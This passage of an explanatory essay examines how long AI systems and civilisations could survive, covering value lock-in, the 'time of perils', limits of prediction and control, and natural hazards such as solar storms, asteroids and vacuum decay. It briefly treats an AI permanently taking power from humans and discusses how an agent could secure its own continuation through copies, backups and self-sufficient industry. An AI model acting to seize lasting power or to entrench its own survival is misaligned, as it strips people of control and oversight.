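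Research has to continue, which is different from a particular agent or society surviving. Research could outlast a collapse, or pass from people to machines. It could also stop in a society that survives well, such as one that has banned new technology to keep its values fixed.

The lock-in argument is compatible with such a ban:

1. AGI makes it possible to record complex values without loss and to build an institution that pursues them faithfully.
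2. Somebody builds such an institution, and it gains unchallenged military and economic power.
3. Survival premise: nothing then destroys or overthrows it.

So its values shape the future for millions of years or longer.

Finnveden and colleagues argue for the survival premise rather than assuming it, but they claim only that all this is feasible. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long without growing or inventing anything. Over billions of years, it would have to master space travel and might meet aliens. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, though they note that scientists have studied the universe for only a few centuries.

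They also give a reason to expect lock-in of some kind. If a society has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. This argument doesn't assume that the society survives, because their definition of lock-in includes extinction. But a prediction that a society will settle its values permanently does assume that it survives long enough to do so. Suppose that in every century a society has a 1% chance of settling its values permanently and a 2% chance of dying out before it does so. Then extinction is twice as likely to come first, no matter how far ahead the forecast looks.

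### Endless survival as a postulate

In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler went further than any of these arguments. Their final anthropic principle states that intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and, once it does, will never die out.

The principle takes its name from a much more modest idea, that observers can only find themselves in a universe whose conditions permit observers. Since we exist, past conditions must have allowed intelligent life to arise. But its existence today is equally compatible with its lasting for ever and with its ending tomorrow, so the claim that it will last for ever needs other support.

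Barrow and Tipler acknowledged that the principle was speculative. Its main use was to let physicists assume that life continues for ever and work out what the universe must then be like, instead of asking whether the laws of nature allow life to do so. Tipler later developed a theory in which the universe has to collapse so that life can process an infinite amount of information in the universe's final moments. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which makes such a collapse look unlikely. Even if the principle were true, it would imply only that some intelligence survives somewhere, so any particular AI system or civilisation could still perish.

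### The time of perils

A more common claim is that survival is doubtful now but will later become almost certain. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" in which a young civilisation has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to avoid doing so. On this view, existential risk, the risk of extinction or permanent ruin, will stay high for some centuries and then fall to a very low level if humanity survives.

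Advanced AI could explain a fall in existential risk. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), superintelligent AI would probably be a significant source of existential risk but could reduce most other such risks, including those from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. Delaying it would give people more time to make it safe but leave them exposed to the other risks for longer.

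In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines what the time of perils would have to be like for efforts to reduce existential risk to have enormous value. If the risk is r in each century and the perils last N centuries, then

P(reaching safety) = (1 − r)^N

With a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of getting through two centuries of peril, an 11% chance of getting through ten and a 1% chance of getting through twenty. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century once the peril ends, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth as much as 16 additional centuries of human life when the peril lasts two centuries, but less than half a century when it lasts twenty. Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of death every day. Trying hard to stay alive makes sense if the danger will pass after the weekend, but if it will last all year, the person will almost certainly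 die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time that remains.

He also doubts that the risk would fall far enough. Technology created the present danger, and later technology will be more powerful. Some expect humanity to become wiser or more united, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so if one of them came to care about everyone, it would protect at most twenty times as many people as before. That is far less than the 2,000-fold reduction needed to bring the risk from 20% to 0.01%. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could deflect one towards it.

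These objections do not settle the AI version, which Thorstad explicitly leaves aside because it raises too many further questions. Its defenders can reply that the danger from superintelligent AI may not recur every century. If the first such systems turn out to be safe, much of that danger has passed. The strength of this reply depends on whether those systems can keep later, less safe ones from being dangerous, or whether each new generation poses the same risk again.

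Another reply is that the time of perils can matter even if it is improbable. If the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.01% per century, the same cut in this century's risk is worth 160 centuries of human life. Even a one-in-ten chance that these assumptions hold makes the cut worth at least 16 centuries. In *Charting the precipice*, Rethink Priorities considers a low credence in the AI version reasonable, and warns that anyone who relied on that version alone would have to let probabilities below 1% guide their decisions. But the version it assesses includes moral premises as well as factual ones, such as that the future will be good and that total welfare is what counts, so its low figure is not an estimate of how likely AI is to make humanity safer.

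The AI version also assumes that the AI keeping the risk low will either survive or leave behind protections that work without it. An AI that failed after ten thousand years could return humanity to the time of perils, perhaps after people had forgotten how to protect themselves.

### Why make survival a condition?

There are good reasons to assume survival in long-run arguments about AI, even though it is very uncertain. Convergence takes time, so an agent has to survive long enough to converge. The distant future can also be easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position is hard to predict an hour after she sets out, but who will be at her destination after five hours. That prediction assumes she doesn't crash, just as a prediction of where an AI will end up assumes that it survives.

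Some questions require assuming that the agent survives. A theory of what agents do after a million years, for example, can only be about agents that still exist then, because the others no longer do anything.

Setting survival aside also lets people study one question at a time. A pension adviser can work out how much income a client will have at 90 without knowing whether she will live that long, and somebody else can estimate that chance. The two estimates draw on different evidence, and combining them too early would hide which one was wrong. Similarly, an expert on moral reasoning may have useful things to say about where reflection leads without being an expert on threats to survival such as asteroids.

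Habit probably plays a part too. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write that debates about AI and existential risk usually start by assuming that humanity survives and then ask how likely a catastrophe is. They instead assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what could save it. The same reversal is useful for thinking about the AI's own survival. Someone who assumes that an AI will be gone within a million years, and then looks for ways it might survive, has to name the means of survival that the usual approach leaves out.

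### How the condition gets lost

People tend to repeat conclusions without their conditions. Without its survival condition, Bostrom's conjecture becomes the claim that people will eventually invent everything possible, which is false if they die out first. The omission is harder to notice when one argument builds on another. Suppose that an AI first completes all useful technology, then settles the galaxy, and finally reaches, through reflection, the goal that other civilisations have reached. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each stage, given that it survived the one before, it has only about a 51% chance of surviving all three. An author who mentions survival at the first stage and then treats each result as established has omitted the condition from the second and third stages.

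Taking survival as given can also make an argument circular. Someone might argue that an AI would last for millions of years because its advanced technology would protect it, but the AI has to survive long enough to develop that technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could at first invest only enough to remain stable for a few decades, and use those decades to prepare for the next few centuries. This avoids the circularity as long as each new protection is ready before the old one fails.

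Another mistake is to treat the survivors as typical agents. Suppose a thousand AGIs each start with a different goal, and 990 perish while ten survive by adopting the same goal. The survivors have converged perfectly, but an AGI chosen at random at the start had only a 1% chance of being among them. The claim that "AGIs converge" can mean that agents change their goals or that agents with other goals die. A company deciding whether to build an AGI needs to know which is meant, because destruction may be the most likely outcome for its own AGI.

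It is easy to make the same mistake about the time of perils. Any civilisation that has lasted a million years has almost certainly faced very low risk for most of that time, since a risk of even 1% per century would probably have destroyed it much sooner. But this describes only civilisations that last, so it gives no reason to expect that humanity's risk will fall.

### How long each argument needs

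A doubt about survival concerns a particular period, so it can weaken one argument without affecting another. For example, the argument that AI could permanently take power from humans requires the AI to last only until people can no longer recover, which might take a few years. If an asteroid destroyed the AI a century later, people who had already died out would not come back. Believing that an AI is very unlikely to survive for a million years is therefore no reason to worry less about humans permanently losing power.

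Distance sets a minimum for some of the other times in the table. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so civilisations at opposite ends of it would need about 200,000 years to exchange one question and answer about ethics. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so AGIs from different large galaxies could not begin to compete for millions of years. The times in the table are rough, and where nobody has offered an estimate, they are based on what the argument requires.

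| Argument | What has to last | Required survival time |
|---|---|---|
| AI permanently takes power from humans | The AI system or its copies | Perhaps a few years |
| Substrate-needs convergence | A machine economy that maintains itself | Less than 500 years, on Landry's estimate |
| AI ends the time of perils | Humanity, and whatever keeps the risk low | A few centuries of peril, then indefinitely |
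| Technological completion | Research and development | Unknown; as long as the hardest technology takes |
| Selection among self-copying agents | The population, but no particular member | Many generations; 100,000 years for the probes |
| Moral convergence across the galaxy | Chains of reflecting minds | At least hundreds of thousands of years |
| Competition between AGIs from different large galaxies | Enough competitors to keep up the pressure | Millions of years |
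| Lock-in of values | The institution that enforces them | At least millions of years |
| Final anthropic principle | Some intelligence, somewhere | For ever |

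## Can enough intelligence bring any force under control?

A sufficiently intelligent agent could survive for even the longest times if it could learn to control whatever threatened it. The physicist David Deutsch makes the best case that it could, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that any physical transformation the laws of nature don't forbid can be achieved with the right knowledge. No known law forbids deflecting an asteroid or moving a civilisation to another star, so on this view the only obstacle to either is a lack of knowledge.

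Deutsch argues that every transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. Suppose that some transformation broke no law of nature but that nobody could ever achieve it, whatever they knew. That permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Its explanation would itself be a law of nature or follow from one, so the transformation would be forbidden after all.

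*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a commentary on the book, considers the objection that this is a tautology, since it only says that if we know how to solve a problem, we know how to solve it. It replies that Deutsch is denying any barriers to knowledge, which is a real claim about the world. The claim implies that if no law of physics prevents us from stopping a threat, some knowledge would let us stop it. But Deutsch expects problems to keep arising, and he does not guarantee that anyone will solve a given one in time. One of his examples is a simple fusion reactor, which physicists are confident is possible but which was still beyond our technology when he wrote.

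### Possible, but not in time

One objection to Deutsch's principle is that some achievable things take too long or require too many resources. Deutsch allows for this by applying the principle to transformations "in a given time with given resources". Deflecting an asteroid in a week is then a different transformation from deflecting it in fifty years, and the laws of nature may permit only the slower one. This qualification keeps the principle true but makes it less reassuring, because many of the emergencies an agent actually faces may be impossible to avert with the time and resources it has.

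Even when a solution exists, the agent has to find it before the threat arrives. Suppose an agent needs air to run its engine and is shut in an airtight room with an hour's supply. The door opens with a random ten-digit code. No law of nature prevents the agent from opening it, and all it lacks is the code. But if it can try one code a second, it will get through 3,600 of the ten billion codes, which gives it about one chance in 2.8 million. Greater intelligence doesn't help it guess, because random digits have no pattern to discover. A more intelligent agent might think of attacking the hinges instead, but that works only if the hinges are weak.

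An agent may therefore lack the "right knowledge" in Deutsch's principle when it needs it. Intelligence speeds up the search for that knowledge, but the search may also need experiments, equipment and luck.

### Having enough responses

An agent that knows exactly what is coming can still lack a suitable response. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a book about control in machines and living things, W. Ross Ashby worked out how many responses an agent needs. He describes a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, representing the outside world, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome.

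Suppose the railway's agent wants to keep its server hall at 20°C. Low cooling lowers the temperature by 10 degrees and high cooling by 20.

| Weather | Cooling off | Low cooling | High cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | **20°C** | 10°C | 0°C |
| Warm | 30°C | **20°C** | 10°C |
| Hot | 40°C | 30°C | **20°C** |
| Heatwave | 50°C | 40°C | 30°C |

The agent can reach exactly 20°C in any weather except a heatwave, when the best it can do is 30°C even with a perfect forecast.

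Ashby proved a general result for tables like this one, in which no column contains the same outcome twice. To keep the outcome constant, the regulator has to change column every time the row changes. Once it has used every column, it must reuse one, which produces a new outcome. If there are r disturbances and c responses, there must be at least r/c different outcomes. Here r/c is 4/3, so there must be at least two. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, because only variety in the responses can reduce the variety in the outcomes.

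He stressed that no invention could overturn the law, because it is a theorem about tables and doesn't depend on what machines are made of. But an invention can change the table. A stronger cooler, for example, adds a column. An intelligent agent may be able to design such a cooler, but it still needs the materials and time to build it before the heatwave.

Ashby's law is less of an obstacle to survival than it may appear, because one response can sometimes deal with many threats. Ashby set such cases aside because they make the regulator's game too easy, but a sensible agent would look for them. Restarting from a copy in another city works after a flood, a fire or an earthquake, so the agent doesn't need a separate plan for each.

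### How far ahead an agent can see

Most responses take time to prepare, so an agent benefits from knowing what is coming. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially:

error after time t = initial error × e^(λt)

The rate λ measures how fast the errors grow. A forecast is useful until its error reaches the largest that the agent can tolerate. Setting the error equal to that tolerance and solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

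T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

If errors double daily, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. An agent that measures the weather ten times as accurately extends its forecast by (ln 10)/λ, or about 3.3 days. A millionfold improvement is six tenfold improvements, so it adds only about 20 days.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to argue that some abilities are limited for any agent, however intelligent. They write that weather simulations looking more than about ten days ahead do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Better instruments cannot extend that range indefinitely, because quantum physics limits the precision of any measurement. If errors kept doubling daily, an error the width of an atom would grow to 1,000 kilometres in 53 days.

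An agent may do better to improve its response than its forecast. For example, an agent that can forecast storms ten days ahead but needs fourteen days to prepare would have to measure the weather 16 times as accurately to gain the missing four days. Finding a way to prepare four days faster may well be easier.

Events that nobody can predict individually may also have predictable frequencies. Engineers can choose the height of a levee from how often the river has reached each level, even though they can't say on which day it will flood. Heninger and Johnson accept that this works for relatively simple chaotic systems. In more complicated ones, the frequencies change unpredictably, so the levee may be too low.

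A reader commenting on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the web forum LessWrong pointed out that chaos can be an advantage, because a very weak push can steer a chaotic system a long way. But an agent has to know the system's state and dynamics to choose the right push, and if it knew them precisely, it could already predict the system. An agent that can keep measuring and pushing needs to know much less, because each push only has to work until the next one.

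### Computation, data and the speed of light

Some problems are hard even for an agent that has all the relevant facts, because there are too many possibilities to check. Suppose the railway's agent is looking for the shortest round trip for a rescue train that has to visit 25 towns. There are about 3 × 10²³ possible routes, and checking a billion of them every second would take about ten million years. Better methods avoid checking every route, and a route that is nearly the shortest is good enough for a rescue. This kind of limit is therefore more likely to make the agent less efficient than to destroy it.

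Missing data can be dangerous however well an agent reasons. A flood so large that it occurs once every 500 years on average has only about a 2% chance of appearing in ten years of river records. An agent with only those records can't reliably work out how high such a flood would be. It would do better to dig for sediment left by older floods.

Data can also arrive too slowly. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to vary its manoeuvres by a million bits of information a day. His ten signallers can each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter, which comes to 576,000 bits a day for all ten. However intelligent the general is, he receives less than 6% of the information he needs for complete control.

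No signal can travel faster than light, which limits how much warning an agent can get of a distant event once it has happened. If something explodes a light year away, debris travelling at a tenth of the speed of light arrives nine years after the flash. Debris at 99% of the speed of light arrives less than four days after the flash, and radiation arrives with it. An agent might get more warning by noticing signs of trouble before the explosion. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at almost the speed of light, would give practically no warning.

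### Is there a ceiling on intelligence?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that limits on prediction would stop an AI system from becoming vastly more intelligent just by rewriting its own code. He starts from a model of Bostrom's:

rate of growth in intelligence = effort spent on improvement / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is a system's resistance to improvement. If it stays constant while the effort the system puts into improving itself grows in proportion to its intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, recalcitrance may also rise with intelligence. When effort and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, the rate of growth levels off and there is no explosion.

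Benthall then looks for sources of recalcitrance in prediction, which he considers part of intelligence in every domain. He pictures an agent that starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises them as data come in. The agent can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its starting probabilities by thought alone, because anything it learned that justified a change would count as data. Better data would help, perhaps without limit, but the agent has to collect them from the world.

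In his abstract, Benthall rejects the scenario in which an AI system improves itself and destroys humanity, but he concedes in the paper that his argument is not decisive. The limit he describes applies to an agent that can change only its own software. An agent that wanted to survive would also want better hardware and instruments, and Benthall doesn't model how hard these would be to get. He is right, though, that rewriting software is no substitute for observation, since an agent can't discover an asteroid by improving itself if no telescope has looked for it.

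In 2016, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence similarly argued that uncertainty accumulates as a forecast reaches further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps, and that this fundamentally limits intelligent decision-making. Kaj Sotala quotes this argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) and replies that prediction has limits, but humans may be far from them.

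Sotala's evidence comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which asked, for example, whether Greece would still be in the EU on a given date. The best participants, the "superforecasters", had no particular expertise on most of the questions, yet they outperformed intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. The tournament scored forecasts from 0 for perfect to 2 for completely wrong, with 0.5 for random guessing. Superforecasters scored 0.25 after the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants, and 0.07 after the second. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

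This is good evidence that most people's forecasts about a year ahead are much less accurate than they could be, but it is much weaker evidence about longer forecasts. Sotala himself cites an earlier study in which Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

How far the ceiling is above human ability also matters more for some questions than for others. An AI only has to be better than people to outwit them, but to survive a natural disaster it has to be capable enough for that disaster. An agent could forecast far better than any human and still get less warning than it needs.

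### Surviving what nobody can predict

The best reply to all these limits is that an agent can often survive a threat without predicting it. If the railway's server hall stores enough diesel for ten days, it will get through any shorter power cut, whatever the date and whether the cause is a storm, a strike or a broken transformer.

Buffers like this also reduce the number of responses that an agent needs. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the Principia Cybernetica website, includes them in Ashby's law:

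variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses − buffering

These quantities are measured in bits, so the server hall's four kinds of weather amount to 2 bits. If thick walls keep the hall at 20°C in both mild and warm weather, and at 30°C in both hot weather and a heatwave, they remove 1 bit of variety. A cooler with only two settings, off and low, can remove the other bit, so the agent can keep the hall at 20°C even in a heatwave, with fewer settings than it had before.

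The motion of the planets is a good example of a threat that an agent could survive without long-range prediction. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) explains that the motion of the inner planets is chaotic, and that errors in predicting it grow about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in Earth's position today becomes 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from Earth to the Sun, after 100 million. Measuring the position a thousand times as accurately would extend the forecast by only 30 million years.

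Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated 2,501 possible futures in 2009, each lasting 5 billion years, because a single prediction would be worthless over billions of years. They shifted Mercury's orbit by only 0.38 millimetres from one simulation to the next, according to The Register (2009). In about 1% of the simulations, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun. In one, the orbits of all the inner planets became unstable after more than three billion years. When Laskar and Gastineau ran 201 variations on that future, Earth collided with Mars in 29 of them, with Venus in 18 and with Mercury in one.

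Later simulations also found that a disaster is unlikely, though they differ on the danger to Earth. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) simulated 10,560 futures with simplified equations and found 42 collisions (0.4%), all between Mercury and Venus, but the equations could not reliably capture other kinds of collision. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) simulated 1,600 futures, and Earth's orbit remained stable in all of them. It raises the possibility that the disasters for Earth in the 2009 study came from calculating Mercury's close encounters too coarsely. The 2009 and 2015 results are still compatible, because if Earth's orbit becomes unstable in one future out of 2,501, a set of 1,600 futures would contain no such case about 53% of the time.

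An agent on Earth therefore can't know where Earth will be in three billion years, but it can keep watching Mercury. Each new set of measurements supports a precise forecast for the next few tens of millions of years, which should be more than enough time to leave. A large rise in the eccentricity of Mercury's orbit would be a clear warning sign. Eccentricity measures how elongated an orbit is, from 0 for a circle to almost 1 for a very long ellipse. Mercury's is about 0.2 today and would have to exceed 0.7 before the planet could hit Venus. Forecasts would become less reliable once planets began to pass close to each other, so a prudent agent would leave well before then.

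Monitoring works in this case because the danger develops slowly and visibly and the agent has somewhere else to go. If a threat arrives without warning, protection has to be in place already. A copy kept far from Earth would survive an unforeseen planetary collision, as long as it could run and repair itself without help from Earth. Distance and spare copies would not protect the agent against something that reaches every copy, as vacuum decay would. A rival could also study the agent's safeguards and look for a way around them.

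Safeguards also have to be the right size. Ten days of diesel won't keep a server hall running through an eleven-day power cut, and an agent that has never seen a power cut last more than three days has to guess how much diesel to store.

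## Which natural events could destroy an advanced AI?

Only a global disaster could end an institution that keeps copies of everything it needs in many parts of the world. Finnveden and colleagues argue that natural disasters on that scale are rare, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century.

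Ord's figure is about people, and an AI has different weaknesses. An AI doesn't need food, so it wouldn't starve in a famine, but radiation that a person on the ground would never notice can burn out its power supply. The table lists hazards from local to cosmic. Their frequencies are long-run averages, and some are very uncertain.

| Hazard | How it does damage | Estimated frequency | Warning | What an AI could do | What it must have built first |
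|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood or earthquake | Wrecks buildings, cuts power | Every year, somewhere on Earth | Days for many floods; seconds for earthquakes | Restart elsewhere | Copies and server halls in other regions |
| Solar storm like that of 1859 | Drives currents through power grids | Once in 100 to 500 years | 18 hours to four days | Disconnect transformers, use its own power | Generators, spare transformers |
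| Extreme solar particle event | Corrupts and burns out electronics | Once in about 1,500 years | Minutes to hours | Switch off weak equipment, replace what fails | Shielding, resistant parts, spares |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Ash, then years of dim sunlight | Once in 17,000 to 1.1 million years | Some unrest, for an unknown time | Run without sunlight | Nuclear power or years of stored energy |
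| Asteroid or comet over 5 km wide | Blast, then years of dust | Once in 6 million years | Decades for a tracked asteroid; perhaps months for a comet | Deflect it or wait out the dust | Telescopes, rockets, non-solar power |
| Nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst | Destroys much of the ozone layer | Once in 100 to 500 million years | None for a burst | Work under cover | Industry that needs neither crops nor people |
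| Brightening Sun | Overheats Earth, later swallows it | Certain, starting within 1 to 2 billion years | Over a billion years | Move Earth or leave | Self-sufficient industry in space |
| Vacuum decay | Destroys matter as we know it | Unknown; probably less than once in a billion years | None | Nothing | Copies too far apart for light to travel between them |
| End of usable energy | Leaves nothing to run on | Certain, on standard physics | Trillions of years | Save energy, think more slowly | Very large energy stores |

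### Dust, famine and disease

Finnveden and colleagues argue that machines would outlast people in most global disasters. A large asteroid or a supervolcano does most of its worldwide damage by filling the upper air with dust, which can block sunlight for several years, killing plants and then the animals that eat them. An AI civilisation could keep running on nuclear power, or on enough stored energy to last until the sky cleared. It also could not catch diseases. The closest natural equivalent would be a computer virus that arose by accident, which Finnveden and colleagues think error correction and frequent testing could make very improbable.

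ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) explain in *Extinction of the human species* that a nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could make Earth uninhabitable by depleting the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Servers inside a building wouldn't need that protection because the roof would block the ultraviolet light.

Storing enough energy is difficult. A 100-megawatt data centre uses about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours in three years. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so the data centre would need about 650 million litres of fuel. Nuclear power is more practical, but a reactor needs fresh fuel, spare parts and people to install them.

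AI currently depends on people to keep its servers running, whereas Finnveden and colleagues describe an AI civilisation that doesn't rely on people for anything. A famine could destroy an AI that still depended on human engineers, miners and chipmakers, because those people would be dead or looking for food. Machines therefore gain a survival advantage over people only when they can run the whole supply chain themselves.

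Scientists estimate how often natural disasters happen by counting past ones, and their estimates can differ widely. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists two estimates for eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres: one every 1.1 million years and, more recently, one every 17,000 years. Not every eruption of this size would be a global catastrophe. People in South Africa thrived before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years, which happened at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. Flood basalts, vast lava flows that geologists have linked to several mass extinctions, happen only once every 20 to 30 million years.

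Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids better by tracking them than by counting past impacts. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give an average of one impact by an asteroid at least 1 km wide every 500,000 years, or a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have now worked out the paths of about 95% of asteroids that size, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the resulting estimate for the coming century is 1 in 120,000. The observations showed that this century is safer than average, though they didn't make Earth any safer. An AI that kept watching could also learn which centuries were more dangerous and have time to deflect an asteroid on course to hit Earth.

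Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough object hitting Earth could melt its surface, and that no stock of fuel would help an AI survive this. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was about 10 km across, far too small to melt the surface, and much larger asteroids are much rarer.

### Solar storms

Solar storms, which Finnveden and colleagues don't discuss, are far more dangerous to electronics than to people. The Sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of charged material, called a coronal mass ejection. If the cloud hits Earth's magnetic field, the disturbance drives currents through long power lines. A storm in March 1989 brought down the grid in Quebec, and one in October 2003 cut power to about 50,000 customers in Malmö for around an hour, according to *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (2025). The largest storm on record,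 the Carrington Event of September 1859, started fires in telegraph equipment.

Experts disagree about how much damage a repeat of the 1859 storm would do. The National Audit Office's *The UK’s resilience to severe space weather* (2026) says Britain could expect localised power cuts, but that the number of errors a storm would cause in digital systems is poorly understood. *Terrestrial space weather protection through human-produced mass-loading* (2025), which proposes weakening storms before they reach Earth, says a once-in-a-century storm would damage power grids widely and cites a cost of 2.4 to 3.4 trillion dollars. Transoceanic internet cables should survive. Castellanos, Conroy and colleagues monitored the power supply of four of them while the Sun was active and concluded in *Solar storms and submarine internet cables* (2022) that even a storm as large as 1859's would not damage such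 cables.

An agent with copies on several continents and its own generators would probably survive a repeat of the 1859 geomagnetic storm. It would have time to switch off transformers beforehand, but not to build new ones. According to the National Audit Office, forecasters can give 18 hours to four days' warning of a geomagnetic storm, but they can judge its strength accurately only about half an hour ahead.

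The frequency of such storms is uncertain. Elvidge and Angling (2016), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Determining the Probability of Carrington-Like Solar Flares*, estimate that a flare like the one in 1859 happens once in 100 years. Yermolaev, Lodkina and colleagues (2012), in *Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms*, estimate that a magnetic storm of that size happens once in 500 years. Both extend a pattern in a few decades of measurements to events far larger than most of those measured, which can produce large errors. *Extreme solar events* (2022) discusses one calculation of the strongest storm to expect in 1,000 years. Storms have exceeded that strength three times in about 160 years, which would have only about a 1 in 1,650 chance of happening if the calculation were right. *The Gannon Storm* (2026) reports that in July 2012 the Sun threw out a cloud that could have caused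 a storm as strong as the one in 1859 if it had been heading for Earth.

Fast particles from the Sun are a separate danger. When they hit the atmosphere they create radioactive carbon, which trees absorb, and a Japanese cedar has a sharp spike of it in the ring for AD 775. *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares* (Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin, 2026) lists seven such events and two candidates in the past 15,000 years, or roughly one every 1,500 years. Nobody noticed them at the time, because the atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field shielded people on the ground. Today an event of the same size could destroy most spacecraft at once.

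Some of the radiation reaches the ground. On 23 February 1956, the largest particle event of modern times raised the number of neutrons at Leeds to about 50 times its normal level within 15 minutes. Dyer (2018), in *Extreme Atmospheric Radiation Environments & Single Event Effects*, calculated that a repeat would burn out about 0.35% of susceptible power transistors, the switches that control large currents, if they were running at full voltage near the poles. The event recorded in the cedar was about 30 times as large. If the damage grows in proportion, an event of that size would burn out about a tenth of these transistors, and a power supply that needed five of them would have about a 41% chance of failing.

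An AI could protect itself by choosing tougher transistors and running them below their full voltage. It could also store spares, since a transistor with no voltage across it doesn't burn out in this way. It would have to take these precautions before any warning, because warnings of particle storms come only minutes to hours ahead. The precautions matter most in its power stations. An AI that had switched to nuclear power to survive a volcanic winter would need reactor controls that could survive a particle storm.

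Moving into orbit would protect an AI from volcanic dust but make this problem worse. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes tests in which researchers fired a proton beam at one of Google's AI chips. The chip made an undetected error for every 14 to 20 rad of radiation it absorbed, and the system crashed about once every 5,000 rad. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), such a chip would absorb about 150 rad a year in low orbit behind 10 mm of aluminium, so it would make roughly eight to ten undetected errors a year. But *Preparing for the Next Carrington* (2026) gives an estimate of about 10,000 rad behind 3 mm of aluminium for a storm like that of 1859. At the same error rates, that dose would cause 500 to 700 undetected errors and two crashes per chip.

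*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several layers of protection, including error-correcting memory, duplicate calculations and saved checkpoints. These measures address wrong answers, but they can't repair a satellite that has stopped working or keep one in orbit. In February 2022, a moderate geomagnetic storm brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites, according to *CosmicDancePro* (2026).

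The Sun may be capable of much larger flares than the one in 1859. Vasilyev, Reinhold and colleagues (2024), in *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century*, found 2,889 superflares on 2,527 of the 56,450 stars they examined. They conclude that stars like the Sun produce a flare with at least 16 times the energy of the 1859 flare about once a century. Other studies have found rates as low as once in 6,000 years, partly because they chose different stars. The flaring stars may also differ from the Sun in some unnoticed way, and about 30% of them have a companion star that might have produced the flares. Tree rings show evidence of far fewer than one particle event per century, so if the Sun produces superflares that often, most must send few particles towards Earth.

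### What survival so far can prove

Instead of adding up known hazards, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ask how dangerous nature can be, given that humanity is still here. This approach also covers hazards that nobody has discovered. If the risk of extinction is μ per year, then

P(surviving t years) = e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. The genus *Homo* is two million years old, and using that figure instead lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000 per year. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year, is slightly below this bound.

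None of these figures applies to machines. If extreme particle events come every 1,500 years, people have lived through about 130 of them in 200,000 years, which shows only that people survive them. Electronic computers have existed for about 80 years, so by the same one-in-ten standard, their survival rules out only risks above about 3% per year. Confidence that an AI could survive natural disasters therefore has to come from engineering.

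The human record can also mislead, as an agent's record of its own survival can, because catastrophes that would have prevented people's existence are missing from it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a catastrophe that had probability P of happening in the past and that humans would have survived with probability Q. Among histories that still contain humans, the proportion with the catastrophe in them is

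PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a catastrophe had an even chance of happening and humans had a one-in-ten chance of surviving it. It would then appear in only one in eleven of the histories in which humans survive, so people who judged the danger by counting past catastrophes would greatly underestimate it. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, no one would ever find evidence of one in their past, however often it happened. An AI that humans built would face the same bias, since it could not have existed if they had died out first.

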